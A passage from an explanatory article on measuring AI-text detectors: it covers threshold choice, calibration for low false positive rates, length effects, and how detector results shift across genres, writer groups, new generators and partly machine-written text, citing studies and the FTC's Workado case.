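|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASTDE | 94.94% | 88.5% | 32% | 3% |
| TOCSIN | 95.03% | 59.0% | 79% | 0% |
| LRR | 95.13% | 85.5% | 47% | 43% |
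| DNA-DetectLLM | 95.42% | 89.5% | 80% | 80% |

If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 95% would imply a TPR of 50% at 1% FPR and 22% at 0.1% FPR. None of the four matches both TPRs, so AUROC can't replace measuring the TPR directly.

TOCSIN seems to be a good, poor or useless detector, depending on the column. Its accuracy is low because of its threshold, which Li and colleagues fixed before the test. The test set had about 100 human and 100 machine texts, and TOCSIN's accuracy and F1 together imply that it flagged 98 of the machine texts and 80 of the human ones. With a threshold that allowed one false positive, it would have caught 79 machine texts and been 89% accurate.

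TOCSIN's TPR is zero at an FPR of 0.1% mainly because the test was too small to measure an FPR that low. With about 100 human texts, an FPR of 1% allows one false positive and an FPR of 0.1% allows none. The TPR falls from 79% to zero between the two, so a single human text must have scored at least as high as every machine text. Without that text, the last column would probably show 79%. Li and colleagues conclude that TOCSIN is sensitive to the choice of threshold, which explains its accuracy better than it explains the zero.

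### Ways to choose a threshold

The 20 invented texts, ten by people and ten by a generator, give different results under the common rules:

| Rule | Threshold | Machine texts caught | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Equal error rates | 0.45 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Youden's J | 0.43, 0.5 or 0.65 | 9, 8 or 7 of 10 | 2, 1 or 0 of 10 |
| Calibration on human texts, 10% limit | 0.63 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

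Using a default threshold of 0.5 requires no data, but it produces different error rates for different detectors. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and an open RoBERTa model trained to detect GPT-2 text. At a threshold of 0.5, OriginalityAI flagged 0.1% of human passages and missed 37% of passages by Claude Opus 4. The RoBERTa detector flagged 95% of the human passages.

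The *equal error rate* rule puts the threshold where the FPR equals the share of machine texts missed. In the example, both are 20%. This shared rate is a single figure for comparing detectors, but an editor has no particular reason to want the two rates to be equal.

*Youden's J* is TPR − FPR, and the rule picks the threshold that maximises it. With classes of equal size, this is the same as maximising accuracy and has the same weakness. All three thresholds in the table have a *J* of 0.7, although one produces no false accusations and another produces two for every ten people. Jabarian and Imas found the best *J* threshold for each detector in each genre, using the test passages themselves. For Pangram on restaurant reviews it was 0.0021, so a default of 0.5 would have been far from the best choice.

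Calibration starts from the FPR that the user will accept. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, use a standard version of it. Take *m* human texts that play no other part in the test, and let α be the highest acceptable FPR. Sort their scores from lowest to highest, and use as the threshold the score at position:

*k* = (1 − α)(*m* + 1), rounded up

The detector then flags any text that scores above this threshold. A new human text from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the *m* + 1 positions among the sorted scores, so the chance that it scores above the threshold is at most α. With ten human texts and a limit of 10%, *k* is 10, so the threshold is the highest human score, 0.63, and a new human text has at most a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it. The method needs at least 99 human texts for a limit of 1% and 999 for a limit of 0.1%, but no machine texts.

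### The best threshold on the test set

A researcher can also try every threshold on the test texts and keep the most accurate one. This choice relies on the correct labels, so the measured accuracy is too high, especially when the test is small. A judge that gives random scores will average 62% accuracy with the best threshold on ten human and ten machine texts, and 50.6% on 4,800 of each.

Su and colleagues gave this advantage to the 15 rivals of their own detector, READER, which writes a verdict and has no threshold to tune. READER scored 95.3%. The best rival scored 83.5% with one threshold for the whole test set and 92.0% with a separate threshold for each of the 11 parts. The advantage can't explain READER's lead, because only the rivals had it, and with 9,600 test texts chance would have added little to their scores anyway.

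The separate thresholds caused a bigger distortion. In Rewrite, the largest part of the test set, 86.4% of the texts were machine-written, so a threshold low enough to flag everything scored 86.4%. Most of the rivals scored almost exactly that. Binoculars rose from 49% to 86% on Rewrite, which accounts for about 85% of its overall rise from 72% to 85%. Most of the improvement therefore came from fitting the threshold to the class imbalance in Rewrite, and very little from adapting to genre.

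### Limits set by the user

Jabarian and Imas argue that users should start by choosing a limit on one kind of error, which they call a policy cap, and then compare how often detectors make the other kind. Their 1,992 human passages all date from before 2020 and include news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of review. Each of four models wrote a matching set of 1,992 passages. Claude Opus 4's were generally the hardest to detect:

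| Detector | Missed at a 0.5% FPR limit | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.35% | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| OriginalityAI | 23.0% | 13.7% | 0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 99.7% | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Jabarian and Imas conclude that only Pangram can meet a 0.5% FPR limit without missing much machine text. The table supports this for their passages, though with some doubt about GPTZero. GPTZero's FPR was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which means it gave almost every passage a score near 0 or 1. About 14 human passages apparently shared the top score with the machine passages it caught, so no threshold could separate them, and GPTZero could meet a limit below 0.71% only by flagging nothing.

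The limit of 0.5% allows nine false positives in 1,992 passages, so about five human passages make the difference between missing 3% of machine passages and missing all of them. The 95% confidence interval for GPTZero's FPR runs from roughly 0.4% to 1.2%, so it might have met the limit on another sample of the same size.

A default threshold can also hide how well a detector could perform. At a threshold of 0.5, OriginalityAI missed 37% of the Opus 4 passages, but a user willing to accept an FPR of 5% could have reduced that to under 1%. However, Jabarian and Imas set these thresholds on the same human passages that they used to measure the FPR, so the detectors met the limits largely by construction. All the human passages come from public datasets, and half are from old novels. If a detector had trained on those datasets, its measured FPR would be lower than its FPR on new text.

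### How many human texts a low FPR needs

Suppose a detector flags none of *n* human texts. If its true FPR is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so no false positives in *n* texts supports the claim that the FPR is below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Supporting an FPR of 1% takes about 300 human texts with no errors, and supporting 0.1% takes about 3,000. Any false positives raise the requirement:

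| False positives found | Upper limit on the FPR | Human texts needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 10,500 |

A detector that flagged none of the 100 or so human texts in Li and colleagues' test could still have a true FPR of 3%. Jabarian and Imas include an FPR cap of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000, although they had only 1,992 human texts. Pangram flagged one of them at that setting, a rate of 0.05%, and the upper limit on its true rate is 0.24%. These formulas also assume that the texts are independent, so 3,000 posts by 50 people would provide much less evidence than 3,000 posts by 3,000 people.

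Cui, Meng and Tang (2026), in *NormDetect*, used far more human text than most studies. They set their detector's threshold on 3,000 human texts, with a target FPR of 0.1%, and tested it on 7,521 others from eight kinds of writing. The detector wrongly flagged 8 of the 7,521 texts, or 0.11%, which supports a true rate below about 0.19% for the whole mix. They had at most 1,000 texts of each kind, and only 521 reviews, too few to show a rate below 0.57% even with no false positives. Cui and colleagues therefore required only that the upper limit for each kind stay at or below 1%, and the highest was 0.91%. Their test supports an average rate near 0.1%, but the rate for reviews could be several times higher.

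A small sample of human texts also makes the threshold itself unreliable. Janga and Zhan simulated calibration with a target FPR of 1% and repeated it 200 times for each sample size:

| Human texts used to set the threshold | Actual FPR in the middle 95% of trials |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02% to 3.7% |
| 500 | 0.28% to 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.52% to 1.8% |
| 2,000 | 0.64% to 1.4% |

The average was close to 1% in every row, as expected from the method. But a school or magazine calibrates once and then keeps using the threshold it gets. If it calibrates on 100 texts, it may falsely accuse nearly four times as many people as intended.

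### Why short texts need their own threshold

Many detectors score a text by averaging a number over its tokens. An average over fewer tokens varies more, just as the average of ten dice rolls varies more than the average of 200. The scores of human-written texts therefore spread out as the texts get shorter, and more of them cross a threshold set on long texts.

Janga and Zhan work out by how much. Let *z* be the distance from the average human score to the threshold, in standard deviations, for texts of *n*₀ tokens. The standard deviation of the score is proportional to 1/√*n*, so for texts of *n* tokens the same threshold is only *z*√(*n*/*n*₀) standard deviations away:

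FPR at length *n* = 1 − Φ(*z*√(*n*/*n*₀))

A threshold with an FPR of 1% at 200 tokens has *z* = 2.33 at that length. The same threshold has an FPR of 5% at 100 tokens, 12% at 50 tokens and 30% at 10 tokens.

This formula assumes that the average human score stays the same at every length. That was true of Binoculars in their tests and badly wrong for plain log-likelihood. The first words of any text are hard to predict because there is little context, so short human texts look less predictable and therefore less like machine writing. Janga and Zhan set each detector's threshold at 200 tokens for an FPR of 5%, then applied it to shorter texts from Wikipedia, news and Amazon reviews:

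| Tokens | FPR from the formula | Binoculars, measured | Log-likelihood, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 29.4% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 21% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 12% | 19.1% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 5% | 6.8% | 5.8% |

With log-likelihood, the long-text threshold is too strict for short texts, so it leads to missed machine text instead of false accusations. Some of the drift may also come from the choice of texts. Few of the news articles were long enough to supply 200 tokens, so the threshold is based almost entirely on Wikipedia and reviews.

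Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average FPR back to 5% for every detector and length. Short texts were still hard to detect, with Binoculars catching 11% of machine texts at 10 tokens, compared with 59% at 200. The 5% FPR also held only as an average across the mix of sources. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood detector wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages.

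Length can also distort a TPR at 1% FPR. In Tufts and colleagues' abstract-writing task, the human texts averaged 2,082 tokens and the machine texts 428. If human scores vary more when texts are shorter, a threshold that flags 1% of those long human texts would flag more than 1% of human texts as short as the machine ones.

### A minimum length, and the option of no verdict

The same reasoning gives the number of tokens a detector needs. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the average token values for human and machine text, and σ₀ and σ₁ their standard deviations. Neighbouring tokens are related, so *n* tokens carry only as much information as ρ*n* independent ones, where ρ is at most 1. Then:

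Minimum length = (1/ρ) × ((*z*₁σ₀ + *z*₂σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀))²

Here *z*₁ depends on the FPR limit (2.33 for 1%) and *z*₂ on the desired TPR (0.84 for 80%). In Janga and Zhan's simulation, the averages differ by 0.25, both standard deviations are 1 and ρ is 0.54. The minimum is (3.17/0.25)²/0.54, or about 298 tokens. Halving the difference between the averages would quadruple this minimum.

The formula gives only a rough guide for real detectors, because it assumes that the averages and standard deviations per token don't change with length. Janga and Zhan estimate from the log-likelihood scores at 200 tokens that catching 80% of machine texts at an FPR of 5% would take about 1,100 tokens. The scores at 10 tokens would give an estimate of about 6,000. Janga and Zhan tested no texts longer than 200 tokens, so neither estimate has been checked against real texts that long.

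When a text is too short, their system gives no verdict. For each length, it estimates the TPR from machine texts that it didn't use to set the threshold. If the upper end of the confidence interval is below a chosen minimum, it reports "insufficient evidence at this length" for every text of that length. This decision doesn't depend on the text's own score, so it doesn't change the FPR among the texts that do get a verdict. With a minimum TPR of 80%, the system gave no verdicts. With a minimum of 50%, it gave verdicts only for Binoculars at 200 tokens.

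Using the top of the interval makes the rule lenient when data are scarce. A researcher with only a few machine texts will get a wide interval, and the system will give verdicts because its performance is so uncertain. Using the bottom of the interval would be safer for someone facing an accusation.

### C@1 and the Brier score

Ordinary accuracy counts "undecided" as wrong, which encourages a judge to guess. *C@1*, one of the measures in the PAN competition, gives partial credit instead:

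C@1 = (correct + undecided × correct / all) / all

Each undecided text earns the judge's share of correct answers over the whole test. On the 20 invented texts, a threshold of 0.5 gives 17 correct answers. Suppose the judge leaves undecided the two texts that score between 0.43 and 0.48. One of those answers was right and the other wrong, so it now has 16 correct, two wrong and two undecided:

C@1 = (16 + 2 × 16/20) / 20 = 0.88

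This is better than the original 0.85. If the judge instead leaves all four texts between 0.4 and 0.6 undecided, it has 14 correct answers and C@1 falls to 0.84, because it would have got three of those four right. Abstaining improves C@1 only on texts where the judge's accuracy would be lower than its overall share of correct answers. A judge that never decides scores zero. The penalty in C@1 is still the same for a false accusation and a miss.

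The *Brier score* measures how accurate a judge's stated probabilities are. It is the average squared difference between the judge's probability that a machine wrote the text and the true label, which is 1 for machine text and 0 for human text. Lower scores are better, and a judge that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

Suppose two judges each flag the same ten texts, of which a machine wrote eight. One gives every text a probability of 0.8, and the other gives every text 0.99:

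- The judge that answers 0.8 scores (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.16.
- The judge that answers 0.99 scores (8 × 0.01² + 2 × 0.99²)/10 = 0.196.

They are equally accurate, but the second is far too confident, and someone reading "99%" beside their own essay would have good reason to object. AUROC doesn't measure this fault because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving the scores of all 20 invented texts preserves their order, so the AUROC remains 0.93. But the Brier score rises from 0.115 to 0.224, and at a threshold of 0.5 the judge no longer flags anything.

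Like the instructor's "98%", a good Brier score applies only to the mix of texts in the test.

### When a strict limit is the wrong choice

An FPR limit should be reported with the TPR, because a detector can easily achieve a low FPR if it misses much of the machine text. The RoBERTa detector in Jabarian and Imas's test met the 1% limit but missed more than 99% of the machine passages. Cui and colleagues' detector, which had a target FPR of 0.1%, missed 44.5% of machine texts, many of which had been deliberately altered to avoid detection.

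Even when both figures are available, a strict limit on false flags makes sense only if they do serious harm. Jabarian and Imas recommend a lower threshold where missed machine text does more harm. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the number of extra machine texts caught, multiplied by the harm of missing one, exceeds the number of extra human texts flagged, multiplied by the harm of flagging one.

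Suppose a company wants to remove machine writing from 10,000 web pages before training a language model on them, and half the pages are machine-written. A false flag loses the company one usable page but accuses nobody. Detector A, with its FPR of 1%, discards 50 human pages and leaves 950 machine ones, so 16% of the remaining pages are machine-written. Detector C, with its FPR of 19%, discards 950 human pages and leaves 50 machine ones, or 1.2% of what remains. The company would probably prefer C.

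A lenient threshold can also suit a first screening. If skilled readers check every story that a detector flags, using C instead of A on the editor's 10,000 stories lets them catch up to 90 more machine-written ones, but they also have 1,800 more stories to read. This is fair only if the readers don't treat a flag as evidence of guilt.

TPR at 1% FPR can be a poor measure for comparing a generator's prose with human prose, because it depends on where the most machine-like 1% of human texts score. A few treaties or badly transcribed podcasts could change it drastically. AUROC and accuracy use all the texts, so a few odd ones affect them much less.

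## Testing whether a result holds for other texts, writers and models

A detector's error rates, and any threshold chosen from them, depend on the texts, writers and generators in the test. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took action against a company that had advertised an accuracy figure for kinds of text that were not in the test that produced it.

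### The Workado case

Workado sold an "AI Content Detector" that it advertised as 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and other models. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado hadn't built the model behind the product, and hadn't tested it on the marketing copy that customers typically submitted. Students in Norway had trained the model for an undergraduate thesis, using equal numbers of research abstracts by humans and by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure came from their test on academic text.

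The students had also published results for non-academic text, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it detected 53.2% of the machine texts. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and machine texts, the false positive rate was about 4%, so most of the errors were missed machine texts.

When the FTC announced a proposed settlement in April 2025, it called the 53% an "accuracy rate" and said the product did no better than a coin toss. But in the complaint, this figure is the share of machine text detected, which is a TPR. A coin toss would also flag half the machine texts, but it would flag half the human ones too. The comparison isn't needed to make the case against the advertisement, since 74.5% is far below 98.3%.

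According to the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order, which the FTC made final in August, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for those claims.

### Changing one thing at a time

Workado's customers submitted different kinds of text from the students' abstracts, and used different generators. When both change at once, a drop in accuracy doesn't reveal which one caused it. It is more informative to change one thing at a time and leave the threshold where it was:

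| What changes | What to hold fixed | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | Generator, instruction, text length | TPR, FPR and AUROC |
| Human writers | Genre, writing task, text length | FPR for each group |
| Generator | Human texts, prompts, instruction | TPR for each generator |
| Degree of machine involvement | Source texts, generator | Share flagged at each level |

If the threshold stays fixed, a new generator can change only the TPR and a new group of human writers can change only the FPR, unless the other set of texts changes too. A new genre can change both rates.

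Holding everything else fixed is difficult because human and machine texts usually come from different sources. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) tested this on 1,882 Russian documents. A classifier given only each document's source label, and none of its text, had a median AUROC of 1.

### Genre

Reinhart and colleagues first tested their grammar-based HAP-E classifiers on the sister corpus of American English. This was a fairly small change, since the generators were the same and many of the genres overlapped. Accuracy was still typically 93% to 98%, and was just as high for classifiers trained on the sister corpus and tested on HAP-E.

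Accuracy dropped sharply on a set of arXiv abstracts. Classifiers trained on text from instruction-tuned models still did better than chance, but those trained on text from the Llama base models scored 50%. Reinhart and colleagues conclude that generalising to other models or kinds of text is difficult. That seems right, but the test can't show which is harder, because both changed at once. GPT-3.5, which wasn't one of the HAP-E generators, wrote the machine abstracts from titles instead of continuing a passage.

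Two more sets of texts would help separate these effects. GPT-4o could continue the openings of the same human abstracts, which would change the genre but not the generator or the task. GPT-3.5 could continue the HAP-E prompts, which would change only the generator.

The 50% also doesn't show whether the classifiers could no longer rank the texts or only needed a new threshold. A high AUROC in the new genre would suggest that the threshold was the problem, and a researcher could reset it using human texts from that genre.

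### Fifteen detectors on seven test sets

Stowe and Patil (2026), in *Spotlights and Blindspots*, ran 15 variants of six open detection systems on seven English test sets drawn from four benchmarks. Every variant had an AUROC of 0.60 or lower on at least one set, yet 14 of the 15 reached at least 0.82 on their best set. These are some of the results:

| Detector | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC | Average |
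|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, using Falcon 7B | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| DeTeCtive, trained on MAGE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| RADAR | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

The developer of any of these 14 could have published an impressive result by choosing the right test set. Eleven of the 15 variants did worst on one of two sets, both of which contain text that someone had paraphrased or altered without changing its meaning, so genre isn't the main reason for the low scores. An editor who expects unaltered text should give those two sets less weight.

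The ranking of the detectors also depended on the metric and the threshold. Stowe and Patil ranked the variants from 1 (best) to 15 on each test set and averaged the ranks. With a threshold of 0.5, Binoculars had an average rank of 11 for TPR. With a threshold chosen to equalise its two error rates, it ranked first for TPR on all seven sets, but its average rank for precision worsened from 2.6 to 11.7. DeTeCtive trained on MAGE had the best average rank for F1 (3.9) but one of the worse average ranks for AUROC (10.0).

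But ranks can exaggerate small differences. That version of DeTeCtive had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the top-ranked detector, Fast-DetectGPT with Falcon 7B. When most detectors score 0.99 on an easy test set, one that scores 0.95 will rank near the bottom.

Stowe and Patil also trained classifiers, each on 10,000 texts from a single benchmark. Training on the same benchmark as the test usually helped, raising the average AUROC by 0.06 over the best classifier trained on another benchmark. But on MAGE's two test sets of unfamiliar text, classifiers trained on other benchmarks did better than those trained on MAGE.

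Finally, they tested the 15 variants and 12 of their own classifiers on three collections of purely human text: amateur short stories, school essays and posts from Twitter. On human text alone, accuracy is simply 1 − FPR. They compared its average over the three collections with the TPR on the earlier test sets:

| Detector | Accuracy on human text | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| BiScope, trained on creative writing | 100% | 41% |
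| Binoculars | 96% | 50% |
| BiScope, trained on Yelp reviews | 94% | 61% |
| RoBERTa, trained on H3C+ | 74% | 83% |
| DeTeCtive, trained on M4GT | 67% | 85% |

None of the 27 detectors exceeded 80% in both columns. This is a serious weakness in open detectors used as supplied, though some might exceed 80% in both with a better threshold. The two columns also come from different texts, including the paraphrased ones, so a detector could do better in both where the machine text is unaltered. The test included no commercial detectors.

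### Groups of human writers

In the best-known study of differences between writers, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

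Liang and colleagues argue that non-native writers use a narrower range of words, which makes their text more predictable. To test this, they had ChatGPT replace the word choices in the TOEFL essays with more native-sounding ones, and the average share flagged fell to 12%. This is good evidence for their explanation, because the detectors flagged fewer essays even though the essays were now partly machine-written. The researchers also had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, which raised the share flagged from 5% to 57%. This is weaker evidence, because ChatGPT had edited those essays and some of the flags may have been correct.

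The study is now mainly of historical interest. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, and the two groups of essays differed in age, topic and source as well as native language.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, held the author and content fixed. They collected 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, each with a version corrected by a professional human editor, and ran 13 open detectors on both versions. These are some of the results for manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of them too early for ChatGPT:

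| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Correcting non-native English made the MAGE classifier flag fewer texts but made Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ flag more, which suggests that detectors do not all simply penalise non-native English. One possible reason for the increase is that correcting mistakes also removes improbable words, which makes the text more predictable.

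The choice of detector mattered far more than the editing did. Some of the highest rates probably reflect default thresholds that don't suit academic prose. The study has no native-speaking authors for comparison, so it can't show whether non-native writers face more false accusations.

That comparison needs writers from different groups who did the same task. In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) used student essays, about 41,700 according to Pindrop, the company where they did the work. They tested 16 detectors for bias by gender, race or ethnicity, economic status and whether the student was still learning English. They used regression, which can estimate the effect of one attribute while allowing for the others. This matters because English learners may also differ from other students in income or ethnicity. Kirichenko counts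 the study among those showing that detector scores vary between groups.

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) reports that Desklib, an open detector, has a "recall" of 0.77 on essays by English learners and 0.85 on other students' essays. If "recall" here means the share of human essays left unflagged, the false positive rates are 23% and 15%, but the paper isn't clear enough about its metrics to be sure.

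At least one company, GPTZero, reports no gap. It says that version 5.0 of its detector wrongly flagged none of 10,402 student essays, including 914 by English learners. Finding no errors in 914 texts supports an FPR below about 0.33% for that group. But the company ran the test itself, on a public collection that may have been in the detector's training data.

Comparing groups requires many texts from each. If the true false positive rates are 1% and 3%, a study needs about 765 texts per group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Liang and colleagues needed far fewer only because the gap they found was large.

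### New generators

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) changed only the generator and kept the human texts fixed, using 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018. Each of 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, reduced every abstract to its key points and wrote a new abstract from them. The researchers trained classifiers on the pairs of human and generated abstracts, and used other human abstracts to set the thresholds for an FPR of 1%.

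Classifiers trained on the same model version they were tested on had a median TPR of 99.9%. In practice, a detector often has to judge text from a new model before anyone can retrain the detector, so the study also tested classifiers trained only on the same company's earlier versions. The TPR was still at least 85% for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. It fell to 26.6% for GPT-5 and to 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, compared with 99.2% for Meta's previous release, Llama 4.

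Detectors don't lose accuracy at a steady rate as new models are released. A classifier trained on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and never updated still caught 86% of the abstracts written by Qwen3.8, several releases later, while one trained on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of those written by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI version. Updating a detector can also make it miss text from older models. Classifiers trained only on the three newest OpenAI versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's abstracts.

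Changes in vocabulary predicted many of these failures. Nakajima and Mizuno compared the word frequencies of two versions, *P* and *Q*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

Here *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and each sum runs over all words. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the versions share no words. Suppose two models use only the words "crucial" and "key". One writes "crucial" 75% of the time and "key" 25%, and the other does the reverse. *M* is then 50% for each word, and the divergence is 0.19.

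Across all 253 pairs of versions, the TPR tended to be lower when the divergence was larger (rank correlation −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two versions furthest in vocabulary from their closest predecessors. Measuring the divergence requires only a sample of the new model's writing, so it could serve as an early warning. But with only two collapses observed, it's unclear how large a divergence should trigger a retest.

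Detecting all 23 versions at once involved a trade-off between missing LLM-generated abstracts and flagging human ones. Flagging every abstract that at least one of the 23 specialised classifiers flagged caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's abstracts, but also 11.9% of the human ones. (If the classifiers' errors had been independent, they would have flagged 1 − 0.99²³, or 21%, of the human abstracts.) A single classifier trained on a mix of all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Keeping the 23 classifiers and setting their combined threshold for an FPR of about 1% was a better compromise. The median TPR was then 99.3%, although the combination still missed about one in six of Muse-Glimmer's abstracts.

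Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram, the commercial detector that did best in Jabarian and Imas's comparison. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. Its miss rate on machine abstracts ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, even though Nakajima and Mizuno counted a text as detected if Pangram called it only "AI-assisted". Newer models weren't consistently harder to detect.

### The same model with a different instruction

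Epoch AI, a research group, tested the same version of Pangram, 3.3.2, along with GPTZero and Originality.ai. The test used 495 human passages of about 500 words by 99 authors, from before 2022 and divided equally between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. For each author, Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages and had each model write a new one in the same style. Each model then wrote on the same topic from a basic request of a few words, without the examples.

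| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Machine text missed, basic request | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Machine text missed, style imitated | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Scientific text missed, style imitated | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The model and topic stayed the same, so the changed instruction must account for most of the extra misses. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower the miss rate on imitated text to 6.1% for Pangram and 8.8% for GPTZero.

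The results for individual models are much less certain. Pangram missed 16 of 33 scientific passages (48%) in which Gemini imitated an author, with a 95% interval of 33% to 65%.

Pangram caught every passage written from a basic request but missed up to four in five of the PNAS abstracts, which LLMs had written from an author's own key points. The abstracts were also shorter than the passages and came from different LLMs. A high TPR on text from basic requests is therefore a poor guide to how many rewritten texts a detector will catch.

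A new instruction to the models writing the text can also move different judges' scores in opposite directions. Kirichenko gave the same models the same tasks but changed the wording from a neutral specification to a request to avoid typical features of machine text. This lowered the average machine score from three methods but raised the score from a language model acting as judge. A retest with one judge may therefore be a poor guide to another's results.

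### Texts that are partly machine-written

Many real texts are part human and part machine-written. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *C-HAT-Bench*, started with 5,000 human texts in Chinese and had six models produce about 240,000 variants of them. In the reference condition, a model continued the first 30 tokens of a human text. In others, models replaced part of the text or rewrote all of it. These are the AUROCs of three of the 17 detectors they tested on whole texts:

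| Machine contribution | Binoculars | SpecDetect | BLOOMZ-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation after 30 tokens | 0.874 | 0.895 | 0.979 |
| 50–75% of the text, in one block | 0.770 | 0.851 | 0.817 |
| 50–75%, scattered | 0.673 | 0.829 | 0.768 |
| 15–35%, in one block | 0.634 | 0.777 | 0.808 |
| 15–35%, scattered | 0.579 | 0.748 | 0.746 |
| Light rewriting of the whole text | 0.626 | 0.763 | 0.668 |
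| Deep rewriting of the whole text | 0.648 | 0.773 | 0.634 |

Dilution can explain part of the drop. If a detector averages a score over all tokens, and a model wrote a share *f* of them, the average score moves only *f* times as far from the human average. Under the normal model, with *d* as the distance for fully machine-written text:

AUROC = Φ(*f* × *d*/√2)

For Binoculars, which starts from a score of 0.874, the formula predicts 0.61 when 25% of the text is machine-written and 0.76 when 62.5% is. The measured scores were 0.634 and 0.770 when the machine-written text formed a single block. Scattered passages were harder to detect than predicted, and SpecDetect's score fell less than predicted.

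Across all 17 detectors, the average AUROC was 0.73 for continuations and 0.65 for the other conditions. Yang and colleagues report this as a 12% relative decrease, which understates the loss because guessing scores 0.5. The detectors' lead over guessing fell by more than a third, from 0.23 to 0.15. The largest reported relative decrease, 44.4%, matches RADAR's drop from 0.540 to 0.300. At 0.540, RADAR was barely better than guessing, so this drop is weak evidence of how mixed authorship affects a working detector.

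Programs that try to locate the machine-written part of a text, rather than label the whole text, can also make mistakes. Yang and colleagues trained two such programs. When a model had written only the last 15–35% of a text, one found no change of author in 70.9% of cases, and the other tended to find too many changes.

### Why two labels fail

A model can also edit every sentence of a text whose ideas and findings are entirely the author's. Neither *human* nor *machine* describes such a text well, and the choice of label can change which detector scores better.

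*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* describes a test with 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Gemini 3 Flash refined each abstract with or without access to the full article, and also wrote a new one from the article alone. Pangram and GPTZero flagged these shares:

| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
| Refined from the abstract alone | 64% | 38% |
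| Refined with the article as context | 80% | 45% |
| New abstract from the article | 97% | 84% |

Suppose a researcher tests the detectors on the originals, the abstracts refined without the article and the new ones, in equal numbers. Someone who wants to find any use of a model will label the refined abstracts *machine*. Someone who considers polishing acceptable will label them *human*. The detectors' verdicts are the same in both cases, but their accuracy is not:

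| Label for the refined abstracts | Accuracy of Pangram | Accuracy of GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| *Machine* | 87% | 74% |
| *Human* | 78% | 82% |

Pangram does better with one label and GPTZero with the other. The share of texts flagged at each level of help avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on how much help anyone considers acceptable.

The paper argues that detectors penalize acceptable editing, but its instruction to the model went beyond correcting grammar. The model had to make at least some changes to improve the prose and make it sound more human, and many teachers would object to a student doing that without saying so. The results do show that a flag from either detector cannot distinguish an author who used a model for polishing from one who had a model write the whole abstract.

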